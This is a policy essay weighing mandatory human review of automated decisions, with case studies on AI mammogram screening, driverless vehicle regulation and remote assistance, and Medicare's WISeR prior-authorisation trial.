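In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, so a programme can halve the work and still have a person look at each one. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which cut reading by 44%, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the areas the software had marked.

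The main worry about reducing human reading is that missed cancers will appear between screening rounds. In the trial's final results, published in January 2026 and covering almost 106,000 women, such cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the group with two readers. The trial was designed to show that the new method was no worse, so the small difference in its favour may be chance. The women did not have to wait for an extra step, because the software ran before the first reader opened the file.

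A larger German study shows what might happen if nobody read the low-risk mammograms. Radiologists at 12 sites could choose to use Vara's software, which labelled just over half of the examinations as normal, though radiologists still read those examinations. They used it for about 261,000 women and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.7 among about 202,000 women screened without it. Part of that difference may reflect which examinations the radiologists chose to use it for.

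Among the examinations that the software labelled normal, the radiologists recalled about 1,900 women for further tests and found 20 cancers, roughly 1% of all the cancers in the AI group. Two radiologists read each of these 148,000 examinations, which took about three staff-years if each reading took a minute. If the software had reported these examinations without a radiologist, 20 women would have missed an early diagnosis and about 1,880 healthy women would have avoided a recall. Using one radiologist instead of two would have halved the reading time and probably still found most of the 20 cancers. The software also has a safety-net function, which warns a radiologist who is about to pass a suspicious mammogram, and this led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

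Britain is about to run its own trial, EDITH, which is due to include nearly 700,000 women. In November 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, but warned that the trial won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The results will take years, partly because cancers that screening missed take time to appear.

### The radiologists' case for keeping responsibility

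In *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists described autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced", but did not rule it out for good. The College wanted stronger evidence for software that is more autonomous or whose errors could do more harm. It also wanted a national system for reporting AI errors, a fresh review after every major update, and a settled answer on who is liable.

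On chest X-rays, the complaint about evidence is sound. Smith and colleagues reported no clinically significant misses among 930 cleared films, but by a standard statistical rule, that result is compatible with a true rate of serious misses as high as one in 310. At that rate, software that cleared 1.44 million films a year in England would make more than 4,600 serious misses annually. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 cleared films without a serious miss. A few large hospitals could collect those within a year or so while people went on reading every film, so the College's request is achievable.

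The argument from liability is weaker. Some of the College's members believe that a clinician will always be partly responsible, however much the software does. But the College itself lists a model in which the manufacturer alone is liable for autonomous tools, and the company behind IDx-DR already carries malpractice insurance for its system's diagnoses. An injured patient needs compensation and an explanation, and a company with the test records may be better able to provide both than a radiologist who spent a minute on the film. British law would have to change first, because it places the duty on a human operator.

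Oxipit reported that, at a British conference debate in 2025, objections to autonomous reporting seemed to fade if a radiologist could sign off the automatic report and the hospital had good quality control. This compromise could have the drawbacks of both human review and automation. The software saves only some typing if the radiologist reads each film, and a radiologist who signs a page of normal reports at once gives patients no more protection than Cigna's customers had.

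Software can also get worse without anyone noticing, for instance after an update or when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. This is the College's best argument for keeping people involved, but a person doesn't have to read every film to catch the problem. Checking a random 5% of 1.44 million cleared films would take 2,400 hours a year, or one and a half staff-years instead of the 30 needed to read them all. If the software began to miss one serious abnormality in 1,000 cleared films, that sample would contain about 72 of them in a year, enough for competent checkers to notice the problem within weeks. The hospital would then have to recheck the other cleared films.

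The College represents people whose work is at stake, although the shortage makes them unlikely to run out of it. Physicists and radiographers take the same position. In a joint statement, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*, the three professions insist that AI should enhance clinical expertise, not replace it. They also call for enough trained staff as a condition of patient safety. The radiation regulations contain no such condition. The guidance recommends a "timely" evaluation, but a person must read the film even if the hospital has too few readers.

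The public seems to agree with the professions, since 80% of people in a poll for the College supported AI in radiology if clinicians had sufficient oversight of it. The College's summary doesn't indicate whether the poll asked how long people would wait for that oversight. Ministers may soon have to decide whether to keep requiring it. A government commission proposed in June 2026 that the assessment of autonomous systems should "mirror" that of health professionals, according to HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*. The government has since accepted all 44 of the commission's final recommendations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). Hospitals already assess nurses this way before letting them evaluate X-rays, but under the present regulations software could score higher than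 a nurse on the same assessment and still need the nurse to read the X-rays.

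## Driverless vehicles that must carry or consult a person

A moving car has to act within a second or two, whereas an X-ray can wait a month for a qualified reader. A rule that requires human judgement on the road must therefore either put a person in the vehicle or let the vehicle stop and wait for an answer.

People often confuse three kinds of human requirement in public debate about driverless vehicles. A safety driver sits in the vehicle, watches the road and takes over if the software makes a mistake. This resembles per-case review, because one person checks everything one vehicle does. Remote staff confirm or advise on particular manoeuvres when a car asks for help, so one person can serve many cars. Under licensing, an official decides whether a company may run a service at all. Nobody gets a driverless ride until the official approves the service, but after that no individual trip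 has to wait for official approval.

### From a test driver to paid rides in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each test phase requires 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for trucks over 10,000 pounds. At least 200,000 of the million test miles for heavy trucks must be driven in California, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

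A car company can complete a 50,000-mile test phase quickly. AutoConnectedCar (2026) reported that Nuro, which is preparing a robotaxi service with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, had nearly 100 test vehicles in May 2026. If each drove 100 miles a day, they would complete the phase in about five days. Five trucks each driving 500 miles a day would need 200 days to complete their 500,000-mile phase.

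The time the official takes to decide is harder to predict. The company must submit a safety case, which explains how the vehicle works and gives evidence on at least 14 safety topics. Before allowing commercial service, the DMV must be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", a term that Covington notes the rules do not define. Some later changes, even to the days the vehicles run, require a modified permit and more test miles, so a company may have to wait for an official again each time it expands its service.

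Robotaxis also need permits from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Companies can charge fares under a deployment permit but not under a pilot permit, and both types come in versions with and without a driver. In May 2026, Nuro could test cars with nobody inside, but it needed a safety driver to carry passengers and couldn't charge them.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, completed the last of these stages in San Francisco in August 2023. Two months later, the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The suspension took every driverless Cruise car in the state off the road at once.

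Heavy trucks in California are still at the first stage. Aurora and Kodiak received the state's first permits for them in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *California’s first self-driving trucks are on the road* (2026). A safety driver must stay behind the wheel, and the trucks may use roads with speed limits of 25mph or below only on a direct route between destinations. CCJ's *Kodiak gets autonomous permit for California testing* dates Kodiak's permit to 13 August. Both companies already haul freight in Texas without a driver, although Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request within weeks of starting driverless runs in 2025.

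The California rules may not last. On 5 August the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, asked a court to repeal them, arguing that the DMV had not properly studied the economic impact or given enough weight to the danger to other road users. Xavier Becerra promised to reverse the rules while campaigning for governor, and he won in November (Trageser, 2026, *Xavier Becerra beats Trump-backed Steve Hilton in California governor's race*). He takes office in January 2027, so the rules still stand at the end of 2026.

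### Proposals to keep a person on board

California's legislature had already passed a bill in 2023 to require human safety drivers in self-driving heavy trucks for at least five years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he considered existing regulation sufficient, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). He vetoed another bill against driverless trucks in 2024, according to Safety+Health's *New California DMV regs permit large driverless trucks*.

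The Minneapolis city council went further and passed a similar rule for robotaxis. Its ordinance would have required each vehicle to carry a human safety monitor from October 2027, and the monitor would have had to hold a driving licence and be paid at least the minimum wage, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. On 15 October 2026, seven members voted to override the veto, two short of the nine needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

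Boston councillors proposed banning driverless cars until a study of their effect on drivers' jobs was finished, and requiring a human safety operator in each car after that, according to Insurance Journal's *Boston Weighs Clampdown on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). The council postponed its vote, The Daily Upside reported. A state bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to the safety of autonomous vehicles*, would also require a human safety operator on board. It was in committee in March 2026. A New York bill that covers only heavy vehicles went to committee in May 2025, according to Open States' *Requires human safety operators for certain autonomous vehicles* (2025).

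Unions have had more success at stopping laws that would permit driverless services. Land Line's *New York tees up autonomous vehicle expansion as Texas races ahead* describes a proposal by New York's governor to allow a limited number of robotaxis outside New York City. Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026) reports that by May 2026 labour groups had blocked pro-industry proposals in at least eight states, including New York. Where existing law assumes that every car has a driver, blocking a new law has much the same effect as requiring a human operator.

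The unions cite both safety and jobs. The Teamsters say that California's truck rules could eventually put around 400,000 people out of work (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). In Minneapolis, supporters of the ordinance said it would protect thousands of rideshare drivers. Crash statistics can show whether the safety argument holds, but not whether protecting jobs is worthwhile, because a monitor who never corrected an error would still have a job.

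Companies reply that a driverless service loses its purpose if every car carries a person. The wage bill may explain why Frey called the Minneapolis ordinance a "back door ban". A robotaxi on the road for 20 hours a day would need about 4.6 full-time monitors. At $16 an hour, close to the city's minimum wage, and two rides an hour, the monitor would add $8 to the cost of each ride, on top of what the company pays for the software. Haulage firms also have trouble recruiting drivers. One owner said in ABC7 San Francisco's *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback* that automated trucks would make it easier to find drivers, keep them and keep them safe.

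### The cost of waiting for nearly perfect cars

The best-known estimate of the deaths that delay might cause dates from 2017, before any company in the United States offered the public driverless rides. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, modelled road deaths if automated cars were allowed onto the market when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and if they were held back until they were 75% or 90% safer.

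Kalra and Groves ran the model through hundreds of scenarios for how quickly driverless cars would improve and how many people would use them. Releasing the cars early saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the short run in nearly all of them. In some scenarios, early release saved hundreds of thousands more lives over several decades.

Most of that gain depends on the assumption that cars improve faster once they are in wide use, because developers learn from the miles the cars drive. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Without that faster improvement, cars that were 10% safer would prevent about 400 deaths a year if they drove a tenth of all miles, and 120,000 over thirty years if they drove every mile. Developers also learn from cars with safety drivers, so a safety-driver rule slows learning mainly by making each mile more expensive.

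RAND's model also compared policies rather than forecasting what would happen. If a series of early crashes turned the public against automated cars, adoption could stall and the advantage of early release might disappear. Waymo's published record on serious injuries is already better than the strictest standard in the study, at least on the city streets where its cars drive. RAND's argument for accepting imperfect cars therefore now matters more for newer companies and heavy trucks, which have shorter records.

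### What the crash records show

The main comparisons for driverless fleets all concern Waymo, and count only miles with nobody in the driver's seat.

| Who compared | Driverless miles | Outcome | Human baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re and Waymo, 2024 | 25.3 million | Insurance claims for injury | Insured private cars in the same areas | 92% fewer |
| Swiss Re and Waymo, 2024 | 25.3 million | Insurance claims for injury | Recent cars with driver-assistance features | 90% fewer |
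| Waymo researchers, 2025 | 56.7 million | Crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury | Crash records from the same cities | 85% fewer |
| Waymo, to September 2025 | 127 million | Crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury | Crash records from the same cities | 91% fewer |

Waymo took part in all of these comparisons, so an outside team with full access to the data should repeat them. But the insurance claims, which are a different kind of record from the crash reports, show the same pattern. The gaps are also too large to be explained by small errors in the baseline.

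The average human baseline includes people who are drunk, exhausted or racing. A passenger who chose a robotaxi over a sober, experienced taxi driver would probably reduce their risk by less than 91%. The results also come from the cities and roads where Waymo chose to operate, so they don't show how its cars would perform on an icy country lane. They also don't show how safe another company's software or a driverless 40-ton truck would be.

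Driverless fleets have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would average about 1.5 deaths over 127 million miles, and about a fifth of the time they would have none by chance. If driverless cars were half as deadly as human drivers, a fleet would need to drive somewhat more than 1.5 billion miles to have a good chance of showing it.

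Attributing the deaths is also difficult. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Blaming Waymo's software for that crash makes little sense, but anyone who excludes it must also exclude similar crashes from the human record. Because the count includes only a few deaths, one such decision can change the result completely.

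The average can also be low even when every car has the same fault. Waymo recalled its entire US fleet because its cars could drive at speed into freeway work zones. MPR News links to this case when describing critics' safety concerns.

### Whether the driver has to leave

None of these studies compares the same software with and without a safety driver, so they can't isolate the effect of removing the driver. The safety gain comes mainly from the software, which would drive much the same way with someone watching. In principle, an alert safety driver could make the car even safer.

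Safety drivers have difficulty staying alert. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and also blamed Uber for doing too little to prevent it.

The effect of requiring safety drivers also depends on how much the fleet drives. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and the software has one. Each million driverless miles that replace human driving then prevent three injury crashes. If safety drivers caught half of the software's remaining crashes, each million miles would prevent 3.5. A fleet that would drive 10 million miles without safety drivers would prevent 30 crashes, and with them it would need to drive about 8.6 million miles to prevent the same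 number. The rule therefore makes the roads safer only if it reduces the fleet's mileage by less than about 14%, and doubling the labour in each taxi could easily reduce it by more.

The answer is different for untested software. If a new system also had four injury crashes per million miles, running it alone would prevent none, while a safety driver who caught half of them would prevent two. California therefore has good reason to require a safety driver at first and drop the requirement later, much as medicine expands the use of a new treatment in stages.

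These calculations assume that each robotaxi trip replaces a trip in a human-driven car. A passenger who would otherwise have taken the bus adds a car to the road, and robotaxis also drive empty between fares. If a third of the fleet's miles did not replace human driving, the software would prevent fewer crashes, and a rule that shrank the fleet would do less harm.

### Who goes without a ride

A human-operator rule could limit access to transport for disabled people, among others. About 25.5 million Americans have a disability that makes travel outside the home difficult, and 3.6 million of them don't leave home, according to a 2017 federal survey. Many blind people can't drive and depend on others for transport.

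Some disabled passengers have trouble getting a ride even where there are plenty of drivers. In September 2025 the US Justice Department sued Uber, alleging that its drivers routinely refused passengers with service dogs or folding wheelchairs. Supporters of robotaxis in Minneapolis argued that a car without a driver can't discriminate in this way. Putting a paid monitor in the car would make such refusals possible again, though a monitor might refuse less often than a driver because any mess would be in the company's car.

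Removing the driver can also reduce access. A passenger who needs help getting through the door or fastening a seat belt loses that help, and a passenger who can't leave a wheelchair needs a vehicle with a ramp. Waymo has relied on human-driven vehicles for these passengers in San Francisco. A trained attendant on board would help them, but a safety monitor whose job is to watch the road may not be allowed to leave the seat.

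Robotaxis have mostly come to places where rides were already easy to find. More than 40% of the 91 million rideshare trips in Massachusetts in a recent year began in Boston, according to figures a city official gave GBH (2025). Keeping Waymo out of Boston therefore denies passengers another option but seldom leaves them without a ride. Price hasn't been much of an attraction either. In spring 2025, the price-comparison app Obi found that Waymo rides in San Francisco averaged about $20, compared with about $16 for Uber and $14 for Lyft. The gap narrowed over the following year.

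Rural areas have the most to gain, because a bus or taxi there often carries too few passengers to cover a driver's wage. But companies have been slowest to launch there, so dropping a human-operator rule wouldn't bring these areas a service soon. California's new rules may help a little, since they let public bodies and universities run automated transit vehicles of up to 14,001 pounds. No trial has yet shown how many people without transport would travel more if there were no driver to pay.

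### Remote staff and German technical supervision

A driverless car may still depend on a person elsewhere. California distinguishes remote drivers, who steer and brake from a distance, from remote assistants, who help in other ways while the software keeps driving. Both need a driving licence, but only remote drivers need a special permit, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The DMV had first proposed permits for both.

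German law goes further towards mandatory review. Since 2021 it has allowed driverless cars in approved areas, provided that a qualified person carries out "technical supervision". The supervisor doesn't have to watch every car constantly. If a car can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to approve it. The supervisor must also be able to shut the car down and speak to the passengers.

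The German rule requires human approval only for unusual manoeuvres, which on a normal day takes far less labour than a rule requiring a safety driver for every mile. But it sets no fixed number of cars per supervisor, so it leaves open how many supervisors a company needs on a day when hundreds of cars meet the same problem.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take its cars off the road.

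Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and in some cases cars waiting for replies added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and brought the cars back to its depots in waves.

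This was a review queue like those in benefit offices, but it formed within minutes and the waiting cars blocked the road. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. If a power cut produced 100 requests a minute and each took one assistant a minute to answer, the backlog would grow by 30 requests a minute. After 20 minutes, a car making a new request would wait more than eight minutes for a reply.

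Stationary cars can also create new requests by blocking the cars behind them. Some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, according to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Staff may need to free particular cars first, which is hard if they handle each request separately.

How much the backlog contributed is much less certain. Waymo did not say how many requests there were, how long they waited or how many cars were affected, and it blamed most of the gridlock on the power cut itself. City officials could see the blocked streets but not the company's queue, so the evidence for the queue comes mainly from Waymo. Waymo's admission of a backlog is fairly credible because it reflects badly on the company's planning. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, took a similar view the day before Waymo published its account, telling Fortune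 (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, so some cars may have stopped because they couldn't reach a remote assistant. A larger team of assistants wouldn't help those cars, and neither account separates them from the cars waiting in the queue.

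No law had required these confirmations. Waymo said it had introduced them as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and it responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. In effect, it raised the threshold for review when reviewers were scarce, an approach the queueing models support. A law that required approval of each such crossing would have ruled this out. The drawback is that nobody will catch a car that makes the wrong move without asking for confirmation.

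### A person on board in an emergency

The power cut is also the best argument for keeping a safety driver in the car, who could have driven through a dark junction without a phone signal, followed a police officer's gestures or made way for a fire engine. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake, given how poorly they responded to a blackout. In an earthquake, hundreds of stationary cars could block the routes ambulances need.

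Traffic jams on 4 July 2026 brought Waymo further scrutiny in San Francisco, according to DiFeliciantonio (2026) in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*. Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a bill for national standards on how driverless cars behave around emergency crews. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) linked the bill to incidents in which Waymo cars had delayed responders and driven through construction zones. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reported that city leaders supported the bill.

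Putting a monitor in every car would be expensive. At 4.6 monitors per car, a fleet of 1,000 cars would need about 4,600 monitors, nearly all of whom would rarely have an emergency to deal with. Keeping 100 recovery drivers on call around the clock would take about 550 staff and cost far less, but the drivers might not be able to reach the cars in a gridlocked city.

California regulates how quickly companies respond. They must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and give those crews a way to override the car and move it. Local officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes. The 30-second limit is unusual among oversight rules because it requires companies to have enough people available, not just someone in charge.

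The network is again the weak point, because a car that has lost its connection won't receive the order to leave. Before granting a permit, a regulator could have the company disconnect a group of cars without warning and time how long they take to park clear of traffic. If the cars can't do this, there is a good case for keeping a person on board until they can.

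## Rules that send only some decisions to a person

A legislature can require human review only for adverse decisions, only for cases where the software is likely to be wrong, only for a random sample, or for every case until the software has a good record. Each of these rules shortens the queue by letting some decisions take effect without human review, but they differ in which mistakes they let through.

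### Refusals that need a clinician

Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, a health insurer's software may approve treatment, but only a doctor or another qualified clinician may refuse, delay or reduce it as medically unnecessary. Texas bars automated systems from making such a refusal, even in part. Arizona requires the insurer's medical director to use independent judgement and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation, which would rule out signing refusals in batches, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did. These state laws don't cover traditional Medicare or most large employers' self-funded health plans.

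When the law requires a clinician only for refusals, patients whose requests the software can approve don't wait for a person, but everyone else does. Suppose the software immediately approves 70 of 100 requests, and a clinician reads the other 30 and approves 20. All 30 patients wait, though the law requires a clinician for only the ten who are refused. The length of the delay therefore depends on how many good requests the software fails to recognise.

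Nobody reads the 70 automatic approvals, so the rule gives no protection against mistakes in the applicant's favour. If some approvals are for useless or harmful treatment, the insurer pays for it and the patient undergoes it. A legislature may accept that because a wrongful refusal usually hurts patients more.

### Medicare's approval trial

Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, is testing this design. Its trial, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services that officials consider prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Traditional Medicare used to pay for most of these without advance approval.

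Under the WISeR model from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a doctor now sends a request to a technology company, whose software can approve it. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinician must review every refusal, and the company should normally answer within 72 hours. Doctors can skip the request, but their claims are then reviewed before Medicare pays.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the agency's records and obtained roughly 1,000 pages. EFF reported from these records that two of the six companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of the two, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more requests than it approved.

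Texas officials reported approval rates of 62% initially and 84% after human review, according to EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), which took the figures from the Washington Post. Software could have approved 62% of requests and clinicians 58% of the rest, in which case the rule worked as intended but delayed some approvals. Or the company could have refused many requests and reversed itself when doctors resubmitted them, in which case the first clinician's check failed. The complaint contrasts the Texas rates with an approval rate above 92% in private Medicare Advantage plans, but those plans rule on many other kinds of treatment.

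#### Where the time went

Waits were often far longer than 72 hours. EFF found that one request went unanswered for 83 days. The agency's letters to four of the companies, described in Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, help show where the delays occurred. The Virtix entry also draws on Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

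| Company and state | Problem recorded | Stage affected |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Deciding, or sending the decision |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent when the agency wrote on 27 February | Sending the decision |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still closed after an extended deadline of 5 February | Receiving requests |
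| Virtix Health, Washington | Missed the 72-hour limit and sent blank or incomplete letters | Deciding, and sending the decision |

A clinician's review can cause delay only at the decision stage. Zyter told the agency that its problems were technical and didn't affect clinical review. The company had an interest in describing them that way, but it had also admitted a failure that more clinicians would not have fixed.

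Ohio provides better evidence. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned the agency that its software wasn't ready and said it would approve every request automatically until it was. Yet in March, Ohio doctors complained of waiting weeks for answers, and one reported waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number that follows a decision. If Innovaccer approved requests automatically as planned, clinician review didn't delay the early requests.

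The number of refusals was also probably manageable for clinicians. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 20,000 refusals would take 5,000 hours, or about 13 full-time clinicians over three months. If clinicians also read and approved another 20,000 requests, the two companies would need about 25 between them. A company that takes weeks to do this work either has hired too few clinicians or has a problem elsewhere.

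The new approval step delays patients even when the review is quick, because clinic staff must collect and submit records, then wait for a decision before booking the procedure. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden*, objects to the approval requirement itself, which would remain even if software made every decision. Removing the clinician from the review would mainly make refusals arrive sooner. That could help patients who need to send a missing document, but not those who were wrongly refused and whom a clinician would have approved.

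In June, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) published a letter asking the agency for separate figures on the time from request to decision and the time from decision to tracking number. Splitting the first figure into software time and clinicians' time would show how much of the delay comes from human review.

#### Reports of harm and the agency's reply

Ohio doctors described patients crying in pain while they waited for spinal procedures. In Washington, Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain, applied for an injection that Medicare had previously covered without much delay. The company refused it on 4 March, after more than three weeks, and approved it 26 days later, on 30 March. A clinician was supposed to have checked the refusal, which caused the longer of the two waits.

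His case comes from *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the trial. The report also includes a survey of 16 hospitals, in which procedures that once took about two weeks now took four to eight. Hospitals aren't neutral, since they earn money from these procedures and dislike paperwork, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

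The report's comparison for the University of Washington's hospitals is weaker. According to the report, approval there takes 15 to 20 days, up from three days for routine requests and one day for urgent ones. The earlier figures may be targets rather than measured waits, because they are the same as the limits that, according to the report, the companies must now meet, and most of these services needed no approval before 2026.

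Some patients may go without treatment or seek it elsewhere. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* describes an Oklahoma farmer who was considering going to Kansas for his injections, and a New Jersey patient who had already gone to hospital for more expensive care when approval arrived. Doctors also waited to be paid, and a radiologist in Tulsa reported payment delays of six to eight weeks, although claims without problems are supposed to be paid within 15 days. If such delays lead clinics to stop offering a treatment, it will be harder to get even for patients who never submit a request.

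Abe Sutton, who runs the Medicare centre in charge of the trial, told KFF Health News that the trial "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care" and that the payment backlog was being resolved. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the agency said every company met the 72-hour limit. It later ordered Virtix to submit a plan for correcting its delays. The order was about lateness and contained no finding on the software's accuracy.

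The agency also has some evidence that approval steps can be harmless. Its Federal Register notice announcing the trial (2025) cited an earlier scheme for repeated ambulance journeys, in which emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths did not rise. Those measures would detect dangerous illness but miss a patient who spent seven weeks in pain at home. Hanson notes that the agency's letters to the companies don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. A fair test would follow patients with the same condition in trial states and neighbouring states, and record their pain as well as their admissions.

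#### How companies can get around the check

The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when it doesn't pay for a requested service. The maximum share is 20%, according to EFF's complaint, so refusing a $1,000 procedure could earn a company $200. EFF found in the records that a poor score for accuracy and speed reduces payment by only 5–10%, which would leave at least $180. The agency also pays nothing for a refusal overturned on appeal, makes the company bear the cost of reconsidering repeated requests, and can end its contract. But many people never appeal, so a company can still earn money from a wrong refusal.

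A rule that applies only to refusals also does nothing about a request that nobody decides. The request that waited 83 days had not been refused, so the rule did not yet require a clinician to review it. Dismissing a request as incomplete might have the same effect, and the DelBene letter asked how many requests the companies had dismissed and why. California's law partly addresses this problem by barring software from delaying treatment on medical grounds. A legislature could go further and treat a request as approved when the time limit expires, but some improper requests would then succeed because the company was slow.

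### Visas that software can partly approve

Canada's immigration department uses a similar arrangement for visitor visas. Applicants must be eligible, which includes being likely to leave at the end of the visit, and must not be inadmissible, for example because of a criminal record. Software sorts the applications and approves eligibility in the most routine ones. Officers assess eligibility in the rest and admissibility in all of them, and only an officer can refuse a visa.

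Every applicant still waits for an officer, because an officer checks admissibility even when the software has approved eligibility. The design therefore saves work on each case but doesn't remove cases from the queue. The department began testing it in 2018 on online applications from China and India and reported that the initial assessment was 87% faster. In 2022 it extended the design to all visitor visa applications from abroad.

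The 87% figure measures the speed of one step, not how long people waited for a visa. Suppose an officer takes ten minutes to assess eligibility and five to assess admissibility, and half of all applications are routine. If the eligibility step is 87% faster for the routine half, the average work per application falls from 15 minutes to about 10.7, or 29% less. An applicant who would have waited a month gains almost nothing from the minutes saved on their own file. They benefit if officers use the freed time to clear the files ahead of theirs, and this benefit could be large in an office whose backlog was growing.

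The software learned partly from officers' past decisions, so it can repeat their habits. If officers used to doubt applicants from a certain region too readily, the software will send more of those applicants for a full assessment. An officer will still make any decision to refuse them, but they will wait longer than equally eligible people from elsewhere. A department can check for this by giving officers a mix of routine and complex files without labels, then comparing approval rates for the two groups.

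### Cases above a risk threshold

A review threshold applies to both refusals and awards. The formula given earlier can set the threshold, but only with a reliable estimate of the risk of error in each case. If software gives each of 1,000 claims a 3% chance of error, about 30 should turn out to be wrong. Researchers call estimates that match actual error rates in this way well calibrated.

Risk estimates can become inaccurate without warning. Suppose a housing office handles 10,000 claims a week, of which 9,000 have a 1% chance of error and 1,000 have a 41% chance, and officials review only the 1,000. Parliament then changes the rent rules for certain tenancies, and nobody updates the software. The error rate among the 9,000 rises to 4%, so 360 of those claims are wrong each week instead of 90. The software still reports a 1% risk, so officials review none of the 9,000.

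The officials wouldn't discover the change from their own work either, because they read only the high-risk claims. Underpaid tenants might complain, but overpaid ones probably wouldn't. An office that uses a threshold therefore needs some information about the claims below it. If the threshold is written into law, managers also can't raise it as the queue grows unless the law lets them.

Medicare has added a threshold of this kind to its trial, based on the provider's record rather than the individual case. In June 2026, according to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model*, providers with at least 80% of their requests approved became exempt from review for a year, so their patients no longer wait for approval. A clinic with a 75% approval rate remains under review, and the three-quarters of its patients whose requests are approved still have to wait.

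The 80% cut-off is generous, since up to one in five of an exempt clinic's requests may have failed. It may also give clinics a reason to behave well only until they qualify. An exempt clinic stops sending requests, so the agency will have to examine some of its claims to know whether its record has worsened.

The trial might need far fewer reviews if it also considered the money at stake. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that skin substitutes made up 83% of national spending on the services covered but went to only 9.3% of the patients. That is about $105,000 per patient, compared with roughly $2,000 for the others. Reviewing only skin substitutes would cover most of the spending and keep most patients with back pain out of the queue. It would save less in the trial itself, because WISeR includes skin substitutes only in states that already have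 a Medicare coverage rule for them.

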